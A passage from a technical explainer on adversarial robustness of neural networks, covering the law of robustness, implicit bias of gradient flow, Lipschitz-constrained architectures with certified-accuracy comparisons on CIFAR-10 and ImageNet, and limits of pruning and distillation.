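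A robust network exists if no two inputs point in nearly the same direction. Like the network built from caps on the sphere, it has one unit per example. If the inner product of any two inputs is at most c·d in size, changing the label of any example takes a perturbation longer than

(1 − c)/4 · √d.

With d = 10,000 and inputs at right angles to each other, the inputs have length 100 and the robust radius is 25.

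Gradient flow reaches a different network. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, gradient flow continues to enlarge the weights. Their relative sizes approach a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights while keeping every example's score at 1 or more on the correct side. This problem amounts to maximising a margin in the space of weights, which does not maximise the distance from an image to the decision boundary.

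The small-weight solution favours units that serve many examples at once. Suppose that 2,500 inputs of length 100 are at right angles, with half in each class. One unit can add up all the positive examples and another all the negative ones. By a rough calculation that ignores biases, the sum of squared weights is then about 35 times smaller than with a separate unit for each example. But the score now changes with every training direction. The function

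f(x) = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ) · x / d

has the same weakness in its simplest form. It gives every example the right score, and its slope is √(n/d) = 0.5, so a step of length 2 brings any score to zero. The perturbation makes only a small change along each training direction, but 2,500 small changes add up, much as Goodfellow and colleagues described for pixels.

Vardi and colleagues prove that the trained network has this weakness at any width. The perturbation is a multiple of y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ, and its length is at most of order √(d/n) if each class makes up a fixed share of the examples. Subtracting it from any positive example or adding it to any negative one reverses the network's prediction. Because the perturbation depends only on the training data, it works on every other two-layer network that gradient flow could reach from those data. This may be one reason adversarial examples transfer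 between networks.

The theorem requires n to be at most

(d + 1) / (3 · (largest inner product + 1)).

If the inputs are at right angles to each other, this condition holds for up to about d/3 examples. Random inputs on the sphere overlap more, so the theorem covers only about √d/log d of them, and the perturbation's length is about d^(1/4). For d = 10,000, that means roughly ten examples and a perturbation of length 10, ignoring constants. Real datasets usually have many more examples than dimensions. Vardi and colleagues extend the proof to larger datasets in which only a few examples lie exactly at the margin. In their experiments, the same perturbation changed the labels of almost all examples even when the dataset was much larger than the dimension, and wider networks were no harder to fool.

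This is strong evidence that size alone does not make a network robust, but it doesn't suggest that small networks can be robust. The robust network in the proof has one unit per example and therefore about nd parameters, which is as many as the law of robustness requires.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) examines the same training tendency in ReLU networks, where a bias that helps generalisation can harm robustness. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) gives a related explanation. A network trained only to lower its error on the training data will fit simple features first and ignore robust ones that are harder to fit. On this account, the network is likely to be fragile whenever the perturbed data are harder to fit than the original data.

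### Building the limit on the slope into the network

If ordinary training tends to produce steep functions, a designer can build the network so that it cannot represent them. The usual method gives every layer, and therefore the whole network, a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The gap between the top two class scores, divided by √2, is then a certified l2 radius, meaning that no smaller perturbation can change the prediction.

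Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to constrain a layer whose weight matrix is W. All three can use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

- A penalty proportional to the squared size of WᵀW − I, where I is the identity matrix, pulls W towards an orthogonal matrix during training. It seldom gets there exactly, so the limit holds only approximately.
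- A formula can turn any matrix of free parameters θ into an allowed one. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is always orthogonal. In two dimensions it is simply a rotation, and the free parameters set the angle.
- The training algorithm can start from an orthogonal matrix and multiply it by a small rotation at each step, so that it never leaves the set of orthogonal matrices.

Orthogonal layers also make the product of norms a much tighter bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, because no layer stretches its input, so later layers have no stretching to undo.

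The activation function also matters, because a ReLU flattens the network's function more than necessary. Many designs instead sort the values in small groups, which preserves lengths. Brau and colleagues report proofs that such networks can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and that ReLU networks can do the same if each layer adds its result to its input. The question is open for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with many classes.

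### Why the constraint does not restrict the decision boundary

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that limiting a network's slope to 1 does not rule out any decision boundary. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant lowers the constant to 1 without changing any of its answers.

They prove a stronger statement for two classes. If the two sets of inputs are closed, some function f with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has the right sign on both sets and a slope of 1 almost everywhere. The signed distance to the boundary is such a function, and its certified radius |f(x)| equals the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

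To show that a constrained network can memorise noise, they trained one to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. This does not contradict the law of robustness, because the network's scores do not have to reach +1 and −1. The network can fit the noise with tiny score margins, which give tiny certified radii.

The constraint therefore makes radii easy to compute, but the loss determines how large they become. Cross-entropy can never reach zero for a constrained network, because the network cannot enlarge its scores without limit. Multiplying the scores by a high constant, called the temperature, before computing the loss favours accuracy, while a low temperature favours large margins but leads to more errors. Béthune and colleagues attribute much of these networks' poor reputation to leaving the temperature at its default value of 1. With a suitable temperature, a small constrained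 network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Certified accuracy and network size

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built constrained networks with up to two billion parameters. They used the third method above and replaced convolutions with shifts that move some channels of the image by one position. They proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign (assuming that the image wraps around at its edges).

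The table uses figures from their paper to compare their networks on CIFAR-10 with the earlier designs LOT (2022), SLL (2023) and BRONet (2025). The radii are l2 distances of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 108/255 (about 0.42).

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 0.14 | Certified, 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 18 million | no | 77.1% | 64.3% | 36.3% |
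| SLL | 236 million | no | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

The smallest network in the table is certifiably correct on almost two thirds of test images at the smaller radius, and SLL gains only half a point there with 13 times as many parameters. Training with generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points at the smaller radius and 12 points at the larger one, without changing the network's size. Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt did worse than the smaller one at a radius of 0.42, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Brau and colleagues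 cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

On ImageNet, BRONet with 86 million parameters has a certified accuracy of 37.6% at a radius of 0.14, or 40.7% when it is also trained on generated images. Without generated images, LipNeXt reaches 40.3% with one billion parameters and 41.2% with two billion. Here too, extra data raised a small network's accuracy about as much as a tenfold increase in size, although the two networks also differ in design.

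Size does improve robustness when the design stays the same. Hu and colleagues tested this on 400 ImageNet classes by making a 32-layer network four times as wide, which increased its parameters from about 64 million to a billion. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Going from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width added only 0.6 points.

These radii are small compared with those the law of robustness concerns. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if a typical value is about a half, the image has a length of about 28. A radius of 0.14 is 0.5% of that. If the images are rescaled to length 1, as the law assumes, a score that rises from 0 to 1 over this distance has a slope of about 200. With its constant set to 1, the law's lower bound on the slope is √(nd/p), which is only 2.9 for 18 million parameters, even at the full pixel dimension. The law therefore allows small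 networks to be robust at this radius. Something else limits certified accuracy, and the effect of extra images suggests that it is poor generalisation.

The table also cannot be compared with the robust accuracies of adversarially trained networks, because an l-infinity radius of 8/255 allows changes of up to 1.7 in l2 length, twelve times the smaller radius here.

A certificate's validity also depends on the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in the published code of one certification method. A model that exploited these flaws could be certified as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. A common way of computing a layer's norm can also produce false certificates, because it approaches the true value from below, and stopping early underestimates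 the slope and overstates the radius.

### Pruning and distillation

Compression might give a small network a robust function that only a large one could find in training. One method, pruning, trains a large network and then sets most of its weights to zero. Another, distillation, trains a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one.

Bubeck and Sellke include a version of their theorem for networks in which at most k of the p weights are non-zero. With W for the range of the weights and J for the rate at which they affect the output, as before, the bound becomes

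Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd / (k · log(p(1 + 60WJ/ε)))),

up to a constant and a term for the probability of failure. The number of remaining weights k takes the place of p, and the original size p appears only inside the logarithm. The reason is a matter of counting. There are at most pᵏ ways to choose which k weights survive, and this adds only k · log p to the logarithm of the number of functions.

Suppose that pruning reduces a network from 100 million weights to one million. With WJ equal to a million and ε = 0.5, the logarithm is 37, compared with 18.6 for a network that had a million weights from the start. The freedom to choose the best million weights thus lowers the bound by a factor of only √2. The pruned network's bound is still about seven times the full network's.

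Bubeck and Sellke conclude that distilling a large network into a small one cannot avoid the law either. Distillation improves the trade-off by at most a factor logarithmic in the large network's size, so that network would have to be exponentially large to change the result.

Like the theorem, this conclusion applies only to networks that fit the noise. A small network that imitates a large one does not have to reproduce the wrong labels, so it could have high robust accuracy on test images without contradicting the law.

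A small network distilled from a large one could still refute the strong claim about small models. After adversarial training, the smallest digit classifiers of Mądry and colleagues gave the same answer for every image. This left open whether they were too small to represent a robust classifier or whether training had failed to find one. If a distilled network of the same size classified attacked digits well, the problem would be training. If distillation also failed, the question would remain open, because distillation is itself a form of training and can miss a robust classifier that the small network could represent.
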